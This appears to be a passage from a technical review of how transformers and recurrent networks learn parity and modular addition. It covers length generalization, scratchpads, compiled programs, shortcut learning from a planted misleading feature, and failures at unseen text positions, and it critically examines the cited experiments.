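Longer sequences present a model with both unfamiliar positions and unfamiliar totals. Liu and colleagues tested the parity networks on 8 to 128 bits. The LSTM was again perfect, while the transformers' accuracy fell sharply beyond the training length of 40. Random offsets of up to 400 positions, which covered every position in the test, greatly reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Leaving out the position vectors had a similar effect. Unfamiliar totals could account for the remaining errors, since 128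 fair bits contain 64 ones on average, more than any 40-bit sequence can hold.

### Writing down the running residue

One remedy is a scratchpad, in which the network writes each residue before it reads the next input. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the sequence becomes 1, **1**, 0, **1**, 1, **0**, 1, **1**, with the residues in bold. The network receives the correct residues during training but has to use its own in tests. For parity, the next residue depends only on the latest residue and the next bit, so the network has only four cases to learn, all of them common.

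In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the scratchpad alone did not help with longer sequences. A network can ignore the written residues and count the input bits as before. The researchers added a recency bias, which makes each token attend less to tokens further back. With both changes, the transformers remained perfect when the proportion of ones changed and when the sequences grew longer. Recency bias without a scratchpad would probably not help, because parity depends on the earliest bit as much as on the latest. Using both is slower than the shortcut because the network has to produce the residues one after another instead of calculating in parallel.

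Written steps can also make parity easier to learn. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn parity by generating intermediate parities, and that training only on inputs and final answers does not teach it to generate them.

A transformer trained with written steps can later learn to work without them. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a four-layer transformer learned the parity of 16 bits within a 30-bit input. At first, the training examples included the parities of pairs of bits, groups of four, and so on up to all 16. In each later stage of training, the researchers hid half of the remaining written steps. The loss jumped each time and then returned almost to zero. By the end, the network answered every validation example correctly from the input bits alone. For each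 intermediate parity, attention focused on the two smaller parities that combine to form it.

That pattern matches merging in pairs rather than counting, so the form of training can change which parallel method a transformer learns. The experiment used a fixed number of bits, so it doesn't show how the network would handle longer inputs.

### A program that makes the same errors

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) wrote three programs for parity in ALTA, a programming language with a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. Two of the programs update a parity bit from left to right, one position per layer. One finds its neighbor by absolute position, and the other by relative position ("one place to the left"). The third program adds up the ones and reduces the total modulo 2 in a single layer.

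The adding program counts the ones by splitting attention equally among them and a start token, giving none to the zeros. With c ones, the start token therefore gets 1/(c + 1) of the attention, for example 1/8 when there are 7 ones. The MLP recovers c from this fraction and looks up the parity of c.

All three compiled networks were right every time. Shaw and colleagues then asked how much of each program could be learned from a training set. They took sequences of up to 20 bits and deleted every rule that was never used on these sequences, along with the information about unseen positions. The reduced programs still solve everything in the training set, but they behave differently on longer sequences.

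To test this prediction, the researchers trained the MLPs of the three programs on intermediate values from runs of each program, leaving the other weights as compiled. They also trained eight ordinary transformers on final answers alone. These had 8 or 40 layers, with or without the same weights in every layer, and used relative or absolute positions. Test sequences had up to 40 bits:

| Network | Up to 20 bits | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
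|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Step by step, absolute positions | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Sum, then modulo 2 | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Four ordinary transformers, relative positions | 100% | 54–65% | 48–52% |
| Four ordinary transformers, absolute positions | 100% | 49–52% | 50–52% |

None of the ordinary transformers could handle sequences with more ones than any sequence in the training set. The training data had roughly equal numbers of examples for each number of ones, so these networks, unlike those of Liu and colleagues, were trained on many sequences with high totals, up to 20. They therefore failed beyond 20 because those totals were completely absent from the training data.

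On sequences with slightly more than 20 ones, the networks with relative positions gave the same answer to every sequence with the same number of ones, either always 0 or always 1. Their accuracy therefore swung between 0 and 100 percent from one total to the next, which averages out to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A network that tracked a running parity bit and made occasional errors would probably not produce this pattern.

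Shaw and colleagues conclude that all eight ordinary transformers behaved like the program that adds first. The evidence is convincing for the four with relative positions, which could solve some longer sequences when the number of ones was familiar. But they scored below the program's 78 percent, so they must also have made errors on long sequences with 20 ones or fewer. The four with absolute positions failed on longer sequences generally. Their scores fit the step-by-step program with absolute positions just as well, so we can't tell from accuracy which method they used.

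The 40-layer networks with shared weights had enough layers to run the step-by-step program with relative positions on every test sequence. That program also has fewer rules, 7 compared with 31 for the reduced adding program. The trained networks still behaved more like they were adding. Shaw and colleagues suggest that transformers may be more likely to learn algorithms that need few layers than those that need few rules.

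### Can one network count at every length?

Liu and colleagues' counter needs a wider MLP for longer sequences. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no single one-layer transformer computes parity at all lengths. The proof uses average sensitivity, which is the average number of bits in an input that would each change the answer if flipped. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity on n bits has an average sensitivity of n. The average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer of fixed size can grow only as fast as √n, apart from logarithmic factors. On long enough sequences, some flips must therefore change the parity without changing the transformer's answer.

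Two layers are enough, but the known two-layer designs have impractical features, such as position vectors that depend on the total sequence length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer design with standard softmax attention and position vectors that do not depend on length. They prove that a suitable network exists, but not that training would find it.

*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer without an MLP needs exactly k heads to compute the parity of k bits.

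Another solution is to replace the table of totals with a function that repeats. Liu and colleagues noted that their counter would no longer need a growing MLP if some of its units computed a sine instead of ReLU. For parity, one such unit can compute cos(πc), which is 1 for every even count c and −1 for every odd one. For a general modulus p, two units can supply the sine and cosine of 2πc/p, where c is now the total. The output layer can then give each candidate residue r the score

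cos(2π(c − r)/p),

which is highest for the correct residue. This is the Clock's formula with one frequency, and it works for totals of any size.

In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) prove that two sine units are enough to add modulo p at all lengths. They also prove that a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) hidden units to add m numbers modulo p, so it needs at least 25 to compute the parity of 100 bits. No such ReLU network can be exact at two lengths that leave different remainders when divided by p. For example, one that computes parity exactly for 19 bits cannot also do so for 20.

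Huang and Li trained sine and ReLU networks on sums of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 and 19 numbers, then tested them on sums of up to 811 numbers. The networks received only the number of times each residue occurred, so they did not have to learn attention or deal with the positions of the numbers. Given enough training data, the sine networks were perfect on the training lengths and almost perfect on much longer sums. The ReLU networks had trouble even with the training lengths, and their accuracy soon fell to chance on longer sums. In a one-layer transformer, sine units reduced the amount of training data needed, but the tests on very long sums used the simpler networks.

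The reduction step can be difficult even at a fixed length. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* reports that a baseline method failed completely to teach a four-layer transformer to add eight numbers modulo 31 from 100,000 examples. The proposed method also trains the network on sums modulo a multiple of the original modulus. With 124, for example, the total wraps around a quarter as often, and the remainder modulo 31 can still be computed from the result. The method raised accuracy to 89.1 percent.

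### Networks that repeat the same step

Recent work confirms the advantage of recurrent networks and helps explain it. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) follows recurrent networks as they learn to report parity after each bit. The inputs 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0 both have even parity, so adding the same bits to both leaves their parities equal. During training, the networks merge their hidden states for such inputs. The researchers found no clear merging in a transformer's hidden states, but found some in its attention patterns. A network that counts would probably keep its hidden states for 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0 separate, because the two inputs contain different numbers of ones.

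Recurrence appears to help most when the architecture forces the network to use it. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer--RNN Hybrids* (2025) finds that models combining recurrent layers with attention still tend to adopt shortcuts, which hurts them on longer sequences. In *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026), networks judge parity from images. As the number of switches grows, networks that update a state strictly step by step hold up better than those that can look across the whole history.

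Looped transformers are a compromise. They repeat one block of layers, as the network of Altabaa and colleagues did. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined two designs on a task in which each token names a relation that leads from the current item to the next. The networks trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens, with only the final answers as targets.

One design runs as many passes as the input has tokens. At the position where the network gives its answer, the logit lens recovered the correct intermediate item after every pass, even on 15-token inputs. When the researchers replaced the activations at that position with those from another example, the network usually applied the next relation from its own input to the other example's item. This is causal evidence that the network updates the item step by step, even on inputs longer than those in training.

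In the other design, the intermediate results move along the sequence from token to token. Replacing the result at position 5 changed the next one as predicted in 91 percent of cases, but this fell to 56 percent at position 12, just beyond the training range. Both designs became unreliable at greater depths, where small errors accumulated and the networks rarely corrected them. Liang and colleagues also found that looped transformers can reach correct answers on longer inputs without representing every intermediate state, so a network with a loop does not necessarily follow the reference procedure.

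As of November 2026, looping lets transformers handle longer sequences but does not remove the limit on length. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) finds that repeated passes substantially improve state tracking on longer sequences if the inputs represent operations and positions suitably. Larger transformers with a fixed number of layers gain much less. Additional passes at test time help up to a point, but accuracy still falls toward chance on much longer sequences.

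## Training data with a misleading clue

To find the parity of a sum, a network needs every number in it. In July 2026, Chou and Hoang offered networks an easier option by planting a clue in the training data, a single number that predicted the answer, and varied how often it was right. When it was right 90 percent of the time, one-layer transformers nearly always kept relying on it, while most two-layer transformers eventually learned the true rule. The two-layer transformers did worst when the clue carried no information. This surprising pattern held on several tasks, but there is much less evidence for the mechanism that Chou and Hoang propose.

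### The clue and its exceptions

Each input is a sequence of five integers from 0 to 19. The label is their sum modulo 2 or modulo 3, and the clue is the residue of either the largest or the first number. For example, the sequence [3, 18, 5, 7, 2] sums to 35, which is odd. The largest number, 18, is even, so it is a misleading clue, but the first number, 3, has the right parity. Modulo 3, the sum has residue 2, but 18 and 3 both have residue 0, so both clues are wrong.

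For parity, the clue is right exactly when the other four numbers have an even sum. In the example, they sum to 3 + 5 + 7 + 2 = 17, which is odd, so the largest number's parity gives the wrong answer.

Chou and Hoang use r for the share of training examples in which the clue matches the label. With r = 0.9, about 14,750 of the 16,384 training examples match and about 1,640 are exceptions. A network that used only the clue would score 90 percent on new examples with the same mixture, as would one that had learned the true rule but made random mistakes on 10 percent of them.

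To separate these cases, the researchers tested each network on 2,048 examples where the clue was always right and on an adversarial split of 2,048 where it was always wrong. For parity, different rules give these scores:

| Rule | Clue always right | Clue always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add all five numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Guess | 50% | 50% |
| Follow the clue | 100% | 0% |
| Answer the opposite of the clue | 0% | 100% |

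Accuracy near 0 percent on the adversarial split shows that a network is using a shortcut. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, so the network can be wrong that consistently only if its answers depend on the clue.

The last row shows why the adversarial score alone cannot establish that a network learned the true rule. Chou and Hoang count a run as generalizing if it gets the whole adversarial split right at any of their checks, run every 100 epochs. A network that reversed the clue would pass this test. But their two-layer networks trained with r = 0.9 also ended with about 99 percent accuracy on examples where the clue was right, so they had not simply reversed it.

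### How often the networks found the true rule

The transformers had one or two layers, each with one or two attention heads, and trained for 15,000 epochs. Chou and Hoang repeated every setting with 30 random seeds, which means 30 different starting points. With the largest number as the clue to the sum's parity, these shares of the runs generalized:

| Network | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
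| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

At r = 0.5 the clue is right half the time, so it is useless. Yet none of the two-layer, two-head networks generalized at that setting, while 23 of 30 did at r = 0.9. The one-layer, one-head networks showed the opposite pattern, with 10 generalizing at r = 0.5 and none at r = 0.9.

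The one-layer networks trained with r = 0.7 or 0.9 clearly learned a shortcut. They averaged 90 to 100 percent accuracy on the examples that matched the clue, but only 1 to 20 percent on the adversarial ones. The two-layer networks began the same way, but in the successful runs their adversarial accuracy later climbed from near zero to 100 percent, sometimes after a few hundred epochs and sometimes after more than 10,000.

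The two-layer, two-head networks generalized in 0, 67 and 77 percent of runs when the clue was the first number. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on finding the largest number. The one-layer networks did best at r = 0.7 and rarely succeeded at r = 0.9.

For sums modulo 3, a useless clue is right one third of the time. Chou and Hoang tested ratios on both sides of this value:

| Clue and network | r = 0.15 | r = 0.33 | r = 0.50 |
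|---|---|---|---|
| First number; one layer, one head | 23% | 37% | 37% |
| First number; two layers, two heads | 93% | 0% | 90% |
| Largest number; one layer, one head | 27% | 7% | 50% |
| Largest number; two layers, two heads | 27% | 3% | 17% |

The two-layer networks did better when r was either above or below one third, the rate expected by chance. A clue that is right less often than chance still carries information, because it makes one of the three residues less likely. Chou and Hoang conclude that the distance of r from chance matters, not how high r is.

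The advantage of a second layer is less general. When the clue was the largest number modulo 3, one-layer, one-head networks succeeded in half of the runs at r = 0.50, more often than any two-layer network at any ratio. One-layer networks also did better with stronger weight decay, succeeding in 11 of 30 runs at this ratio, while no two-layer setting had more than one success. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal. Their idea that a network needs a certain capacity to benefit from imbalance therefore fits the two parity tasks better than it fits modular addition in general.

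Many of the successes were also temporary. With weight decay of 0.4 instead of 0.1, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached a perfect adversarial score at r = 0.9, but 15 of them later fell back to nearly relying on the clue, and only 6 kept the true rule. Some networks trained with the weaker weight decay also regressed, so the percentages in these tables are the share of networks that ever found the true rule, including those that lost it before training ended.

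### What changed inside the networks

Chou and Hoang looked for the shortcut in the attention heads, using the tasks with parity labels. They measured the rank correlation between the scores behind a head's attention weights and the sizes of the numbers, which equals 1 when the two orders match. A head that picks out the largest number should have a correlation near 1.

The researchers also examined the output weights, which determine what a head adds to the residual stream for each number it attends to. They trained a probe to find a direction that represents parity, then used a second correlation to measure how well the output weights separated odd from even numbers along that direction. This correlation cannot exceed 0.867 because parity has only two values, so many numbers share the same rank.

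| Network | Attention ordered by size: peak | Attention ordered by size: end | Parity in output weights: at that peak | Parity in output weights: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head, r = 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Two layers, two heads, r = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Two layers, two heads, r = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The "later" value is measured when the adversarial score first becomes perfect in runs that generalized, and at the end of training in the other two rows.

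At r = 0.9, one-layer and two-layer networks both learned to rank the numbers by size, but only the two-layer networks later partly stopped. The output weights are weaker evidence of the true rule. A network that uses the parity of the largest number must also encode parity, so a high value for these weights fits either rule. In the two-layer networks, this value was already 0.80 while attention still followed size, and it rose only slightly afterward.

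The attention weight on the largest number separates the outcomes better. In the one-layer, one-head networks trained with r = 0.9, it ended at 0.99. In the two-layer, two-head networks, it ended at an average of 0.22 in the runs that generalized and 0.62 in the rest. A network that counts first and reduces afterward might attend equally to the five numbers and nothing else, which would give a weight of 0.20. Chou and Hoang measured the weight on a single example from each test set, averaging over all heads and layers, so the weights may be less even on other inputs.

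Low attention to the clue does not rule out a shortcut. When the clue was the first number, the one-layer, one-head networks never gave its position much attention, with an average peak of only 0.10 at r = 0.9. Yet zeroing their attention output raised adversarial accuracy by 42 percentage points, so attention must have contributed to the wrong answers. In the two-layer, two-head networks that generalized, doing the same lowered adversarial accuracy by 28 points on average, though the runs varied widely.

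The researchers combined ablation with activation patching to label individual heads. They called a head robust if removing it hurt accuracy on both test sets and patching its output from either set into the other transferred performance. When two-layer networks first reached a perfect adversarial score, 96 to 100 percent of their heads were robust.

But a network can develop a robust head without learning the true rule. All 30 two-layer, two-head networks trained with r = 0.9 developed at least one robust head, after an average of 960 epochs, but 7 of the networks never generalized. At r = 0.5, 23 of 30 developed one and none generalized. A head meets the criteria if it helps on both sets, which it can do without computing the whole sum. These experiments intervene on finished checkpoints, so they also can't show what caused the networks to change during training.

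### Do the exceptions take over training?

Chou and Hoang propose a mechanism called shortcut saturation. Training changes a network's weights according to the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Once the network can solve most examples using the clue, those examples have little loss and produce little gradient. The examples where the clue is wrong still have a high loss, so they produce large gradients. According to the hypothesis, these gradients dominate and push a capable network toward the true rule.

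To test this, the researchers computed the gradient separately on the two test sets. In the one-layer, one-head networks at r = 0.9, the gradient from the adversarial examples was 8.8 times as large as the gradient from the examples that matched the clue. In the two-layer, two-head networks, the average ratio was 16.8. Chou and Hoang explain that the proportions of the training data alone predict a ratio of r/(1 − r), or 9 to 1, which they treat as a minimum.

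A ratio of 9 to 1 does not mean that the exceptions dominate training, though. Suppose a network uses only the clue and gives the clue's answer a probability p. Its error, the probability it gives to the wrong answer, is 1 − p on an ordinary example and p on an exception. In training, the two groups therefore push p in opposite directions with these total strengths:

ordinary examples: r(1 − p)  
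exceptions: (1 − r)p

The gradients from ordinary examples and exceptions balance when p = r. At r = 0.9, each exception then has nine times the error of an ordinary example, but there are only one ninth as many exceptions. Chou and Hoang measured the gradients on test sets of equal size, so the difference in numbers doesn't affect the ratio. If a network has settled on the clue and the two groups are in balance, the ratio should be near 9. The same calculation gives 2.33 at r = 0.7, and the measured ratio for one-layer, one-head networks was 2.37.

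The direction of the gradients also fits this account. The researchers measured it with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In the one-layer, one-head networks trained with r = 0.9, it ended at −0.98, so the gradients were almost exactly opposed. In the two-layer, two-head networks, it ended near 0.10 in the runs that generalized and −0.65 in the others. But ending the conflict is not enough to make a network generalize. At r = 0.5, the conflict disappeared in 28 of 30 runs, and none of them generalized.

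The ratios well above 9 in two-layer networks are harder to interpret. They come from the end of training, after most of the successful networks had changed, so they could be a result of the change instead of its cause. Memorization could also raise the ratio. Once a network had memorized the exceptions in its training set, training would no longer penalize it for relying on the clue elsewhere, so it could become even more confident in the wrong answer on new exceptions.

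*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows how memorizing exceptions can prevent a network from learning the true rule. In the experiment, an easily learned clue agreed with the label 90 percent of the time, while a weaker signal reflected the true category. When the inputs contained no details that could identify individual examples, the model first learned the clue and then used the exceptions to learn the true signal. When the inputs did contain such details, the model memorized the exceptions, reached zero training loss and failed on new exceptions. High loss on the exceptions can therefore lead to either outcome.

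Transformers can also fail this way on parity. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained them on data with five easy clues, each right 60 percent of the time, and one hard parity rule that was always right. With 8,000 training examples, the networks fitted almost all the training data but often failed to use the hard rule when it involved 10 or more bits. If the easy clues were especially simple, the failure began at 14 bits. Chou and Hoang do not report how many training exceptions their networks got right, which would help distinguish memorization from reliance on the clue.

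Even without memorization, learning the clue reduces the total push toward the true rule. At the balance point p = r, the average error over all training examples is r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r, compared with 1/2 for a network that guesses. The first divided by the second is

4r(1 − r),

which is 1 at r = 0.5 but only 0.36 at r = 0.9. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive this factor for the gradient toward the true rule, on the assumption that one part of the network has fully learned the clue and the rest has learned almost nothing.

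Researchers trained a two-layer network without attention on a parity rule, and used the parity of a smaller, separate group of bits as the clue. In one case, the true rule depended on 10 bits and the clue on 4. Every training example was new, so the network could not memorize them. The network learned the true rule more slowly when the clue was right more often, but the effect was small until the clue's accuracy passed a certain level, and large after that. Even when the clue was right 99 percent of the time, the network eventually learned the true rule perfectly.

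The exceptions can explain why a network keeps learning after it has found the clue, but not why Chou and Hoang's networks did better with a strong clue than with a useless one. One could test their mechanism directly by reducing the weight of the exceptions in the loss once the network has learned the clue. If large gradients from the exceptions cause networks to generalize, fewer networks should then do so.

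### Why the networks failed without a useful clue

At r = 0.5 there is no clue to saturate, and the networks only have to learn the parity of five numbers. Chou and Hoang attribute the networks' failure to the absence of a dominant gradient, but the ordinary difficulty of learning parity could also explain it.

One difficulty is that the training set contains only about half a percent of the 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible sequences. When Chou and Hoang used integers from 0 to 10 instead, there were only 161,051 possible sequences, and the training set covered about a tenth of them. All ten two-layer, two-head networks then generalized at every ratio, including r = 0.5. Networks can therefore learn the true rule without shortcut saturation, even from balanced data.

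Paren's transformers failed on parity in two ways even when the data contained no misleading clue. His networks received 18 bits and had to find which 9 of them determined the answer. With 2,400 examples, they reached 99 percent accuracy on the training data but only 54 percent on new data, so they had mostly memorized the examples. With 80,000 examples and the same number of updates, they scored about 51 percent even on the training data, because the more varied data had slowed training. When he increased the updates in proportion to the data, the networks given 80,000 examples learned the rule perfectly.

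The second possibility is that a network trained on balanced data gains nothing from learning about only some of the numbers. If odd and even numbers are equally likely, the parity of any four numbers gives no information about the parity of the sum of all five. With a clue, a network can learn something useful about one number before it knows how to handle the others. For instance, 19 is always the largest number when it appears, so at r = 0.9 about 90 percent of the sequences that contain it have an odd sum.

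*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) describes a similar benefit from biased inputs. When some bits are 0 more often than 1, a parity rule is easier to learn with gradient-based training because simpler partial rules also help predict the answer, and the network can learn these one after another.

Changing the training method can matter just as much when the sums have no planted clue. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024), a standard transformer added 16 numbers modulo 257 correctly only 1.3 percent of the time, even when answers within half a percent of the modulus counted as correct. A different mixture of training inputs and a modified loss raised this to 99.8 percent. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* matches or exceeds the accuracy of its baselines with a tenth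 of the data by adding a second training target, without changing the mixture of inputs. Failure on balanced data therefore probably does not need an explanation specific to shortcuts.

A third possibility is that the clue teaches part of the true rule. The networks receive the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so they have to learn which ones are odd, both to read the parity of the largest number and to compute the parity of the sum. The output weights support this idea. Before the networks generalized, these weights encoded parity strongly at r = 0.9 but only weakly at r = 0.5. The idea would also explain why a clue that is usually wrong helps with sums modulo 3, because the network still has to learn the residues to use it. But this is an inference from the published measurements, and Chou and Hoang did not test it.

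### A theorem about clues and XOR

In June 2026, a month before Chou and Hoang's paper, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a sufficiently strong clue can suppress the true rule. XOR takes two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same, so it is addition modulo 2. In their notation, each input has d coordinates that are either +1 or −1, and the label is

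y = −x₁x₂.

The third coordinate, x₃, is the clue. It equals y in a fraction r of the examples, and the other d − 3 coordinates are random. The network has one layer of ReLU units followed by an output layer, with no attention. It trains by stochastic gradient descent, updating the weights after each small batch of new examples.

The clue has an advantage because a network can read it with a single weight, whereas XOR requires a unit to combine two coordinates in the right way. Early in training, the weights for both features grow in proportion to their current size, but the clue gets a much larger initial push. The network soon bases its predictions entirely on x₃. From then on, the change in a clue weight w at each update is roughly proportional to

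w(r − p),

where p is again the probability that the network gives to the clue's answer. If r is extremely close to 1, p can keep rising for a long time. The ordinary examples then have almost no error left and there are too few exceptions to make up for it, so the weights for XOR hardly grow.

The theorem applies when the share of exceptions, 1 − r, shrinks toward zero faster than 1/log d as the number of coordinates, d, increases. Under this condition, the network's accuracy approaches 100 percent on ordinary examples and 0 percent on exceptions. This result holds at a point in training when a similar network trained without the clue would already have learned XOR. The theorem does not cover much later stages of training.

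With a fixed share of exceptions, the clue stops growing at p = r, the same balance point as before. LaBonte and Muthukumar found in simulations that networks could then learn XOR if the data had enough exceptions. Some hidden units specialized in XOR while others kept using the clue. In a run with 100 coordinates and 10 percent exceptions, the clue still dominated, but with a larger share of exceptions, several units learned XOR after around 500 updates.

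They also analyzed a simplified case with a single hidden unit that has already learned the clue. The weight for XOR then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2r(1 − r) log(r/(1 − r)).

This rate is about 0.40 at r = 0.9 and 0.09 at r = 0.99, so the true rule takes more than four times as long to grow by the same factor when exceptions are ten times rarer. The formula is unreliable for weak clues because its rate falls to zero as r approaches 0.5, while a real network can learn XOR without any clue. The rate falls to zero because the simplified model ties the unit's output weight to the clue.

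Chou and Hoang's experiments do not contradict the theorem. At r = 0.9, one training example in ten is an exception, and this share does not shrink. Their transformers also had attention, reused the same 16,384 examples and trained for about 60,000 updates with a different optimizer. Most of the two-layer networks followed the clue first and learned the true rule later, as some of LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulated networks did with a fixed share of exceptions. The one-layer networks that kept following the clue are closer to what the theorem predicts, but the theorem does not cover them either.

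Studies still disagree about whether a clue helps or hinders compared with having none. Qiu and colleagues found in experiments, and LaBonte and Muthukumar in their analysis, that a clue slows the learning of the true rule. In both cases, the clue and the true rule use different coordinates, so the network can't reuse what it learns from the clue. In Chou and Hoang's data, where two-layer transformers did better at r = 0.9 than at r = 0.5, the clue is one of the five numbers in the sum. Putting the clue in a separate sixth token, outside the sum, would show whether this overlap matters. If the transformers still did better at r = 0.9, the benefit would have to come from the imbalance itself. If the benefit disappeared, the more likely explanation would be that the original clue had taught the networks which numbers were odd.

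## The same sum at a new position or in new wording

In January 2026, Yudin trained a network to do modular addition from text. It solved nearly all the sums held out of its training data, but did no better than guessing when a sum started eight or more characters further along the line. Training had never put a digit at those later positions, so the network could have failed there whatever rule it used to add, and the failure isn't clear evidence of a shortcut.

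### Modular addition as text

The networks that learned to add by rotation received each residue as a single token, whereas Yudin's network receives 70+60 as the separate characters 7, 0, +, 6 and 0. It has to group the digits into numbers before it can add them, and it needs position information to distinguish 70 from 07.

The modulus is 97, which gives 9,409 ordered pairs. Yudin trained on a random half and held out the other half. The network has two layers and 100 learned position vectors, one for each place in the line. A special token at the front gathers information from the whole line, and the output layer uses it to choose one of the 97 residues. Yudin ran three tests:

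- **Unseen pairs.** The network gets 400 held-out pairs in a familiar format.
- **Shifted position.** The first digit stands at place 0, 8, 16, 24, 32, 48 or 64, with 100 random pairs for each. Filler text in front moves the sum along.
- **New wording.** The network gets 200 sums inside questions and commands that are phrased differently from anything in training. Filler text varies their position too.

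The network scored 96.8, 14.9 and 1.2 percent, averaged over three runs. Guessing would be right 1.0 percent of the time.

The 14.9 percent is an average over seven places. Accuracy was 99.0 percent at place 0 and between 0.3 and 1.3 percent at the other six, so the average depends mainly on how many places the test includes. With only places 0 and 8, it would have been about 50 percent.

Yudin says only that the pairs in the position test were random, so about half of them were probably training pairs. If so, the network failed even on sums it had processed about 270 times during training. The score for new wording is weak evidence about the effect of wording, because that test also moves the sums, and moving them alone reduces accuracy to the level of guessing.

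### Five changes to the training

Yudin then changed the training in five ways:

- **Varied positions.** Filler text puts the first digit at a randomly chosen place.
- **A widening range.** The first digit stands between places 10 and 30 for the first third of training, between 10 and 50 for the second, and between 10 and 70 for the last.
- **Four versions of each sum.** The network processes every pair in four forms, and a consistency penalty discourages it from treating them differently.
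- **Varied templates.** Of the training texts, 40 percent use filler, 40 percent use ordinary sentences and 20 percent use both.
- **Boundary markers.** Special tokens mark the start and end of the sum.

The consistency penalty is the average squared difference between the logits of two versions, taken over all six pairs of versions. Training minimizes

loss = answer loss + consistency penalty.

The penalty is zero whenever all four versions produce the same logits, even if the answer is wrong. The penalty can help the network carry a correct answer from one version to another, but the network still has to learn that answer from the ordinary loss.

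Yudin tested "position training", which uses the first three changes, and "full training", which uses all five. A third network had full training but used ALiBi in place of position vectors. ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens.

| Training | Unseen pairs | Shifted position | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8% | 14.9% | 1.2% |
| Position training | 96.5% | 71.7% | 60.3% |
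| Full training | 96.0% | 73.7% | 80.5% |
| Full training with ALiBi | 21.4% | 34.3% | 15.5% |

Position training raised accuracy on new wording to 60.3 percent without varied templates, so much of the original failure on that test probably came from position. Full training added another 20 points, and accuracy reached 94.5 percent when the test sums also had boundary markers. But full training introduced the templates and the markers together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Yudin also did not train a network with varied positions alone, which would show whether the widening range and the consistency penalty are needed.

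The results for each starting place show what the new training achieved:

| Training | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Position training | 5.7% | 8.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 97.3% | 98.3% | 97.7% |
| Full training | 5.0% | 22.3% | 96.7% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Full training with ALiBi | 32.0% | 30.7% | 33.7% | 33.3% | 39.7% | 35.0% | 36.0% |

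The repaired networks worked at the positions their training covered and mostly failed at 0 and 8, which it had skipped. They worked at far more positions than the original network, but lost the one position where it had succeeded. Yudin calls the low scores at 0 and 8 expected because training didn't cover those positions, but treats the original network's failure as catastrophic, even though that network also failed only at positions outside its training range.

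### Position vectors that were never trained

In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) prove that a position vector receives no gradient if no training example uses its place. It keeps its random starting value except for any shrinkage from weight decay, which would be only about 5 percent over all of training with Yudin's settings. At place 16, the original network would therefore have been adding nearly random numbers to each digit's embedding.

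The later vectors may have had some training, because Yudin pads every line to 100 places with blank tokens and does not report whether these were masked from attention. Even so, the network would never have learned to read a digit in those places.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a task without arithmetic. They trained a network with a single attention head, on sequences of length 8 to 16, to copy the token a fixed number of places before the end. With learned position vectors, the network was always right at those lengths but scored about 7 percent on longer sequences, where guessing would give 5 percent. Stretching the trained vectors over the longer range, reusing the last trained vector, and rescaling the position numbers all failed to help. With rotary embeddings, which depend on the distance between tokens, accuracy was still 83 percent at length 48.

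A network with learned position vectors is therefore likely to fail at new positions, even if it adds correctly wherever it can read the digits.

The repaired networks may have failed at places 0 and 8 because they had learned to ignore whatever those places contained. During position training, filler text occupied the first ten places of every example, so the networks never had sums to read there. The vectors for those places were still in use, so untrained vectors cannot explain the failure.

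Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, found a similar problem in ordinary addition. A one-layer transformer trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, written like 49+07=056, gave the exact answer 92.0 percent of the time. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra leading zero in each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08 percent. Only the last three character positions were new to the model, but most of the others now held a different part of the sum. The third character, for example, was a digit instead of a plus sign.

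Shintani also tried position schemes based on place value or the symmetry of addition, but accuracy on the new layout stayed near zero. Including the new layout in training raised accuracy on it to 44.3 percent but lowered accuracy on the old layout to 58.9 percent. The network used vectors of only 16 numbers, so it may have been too small to learn both.

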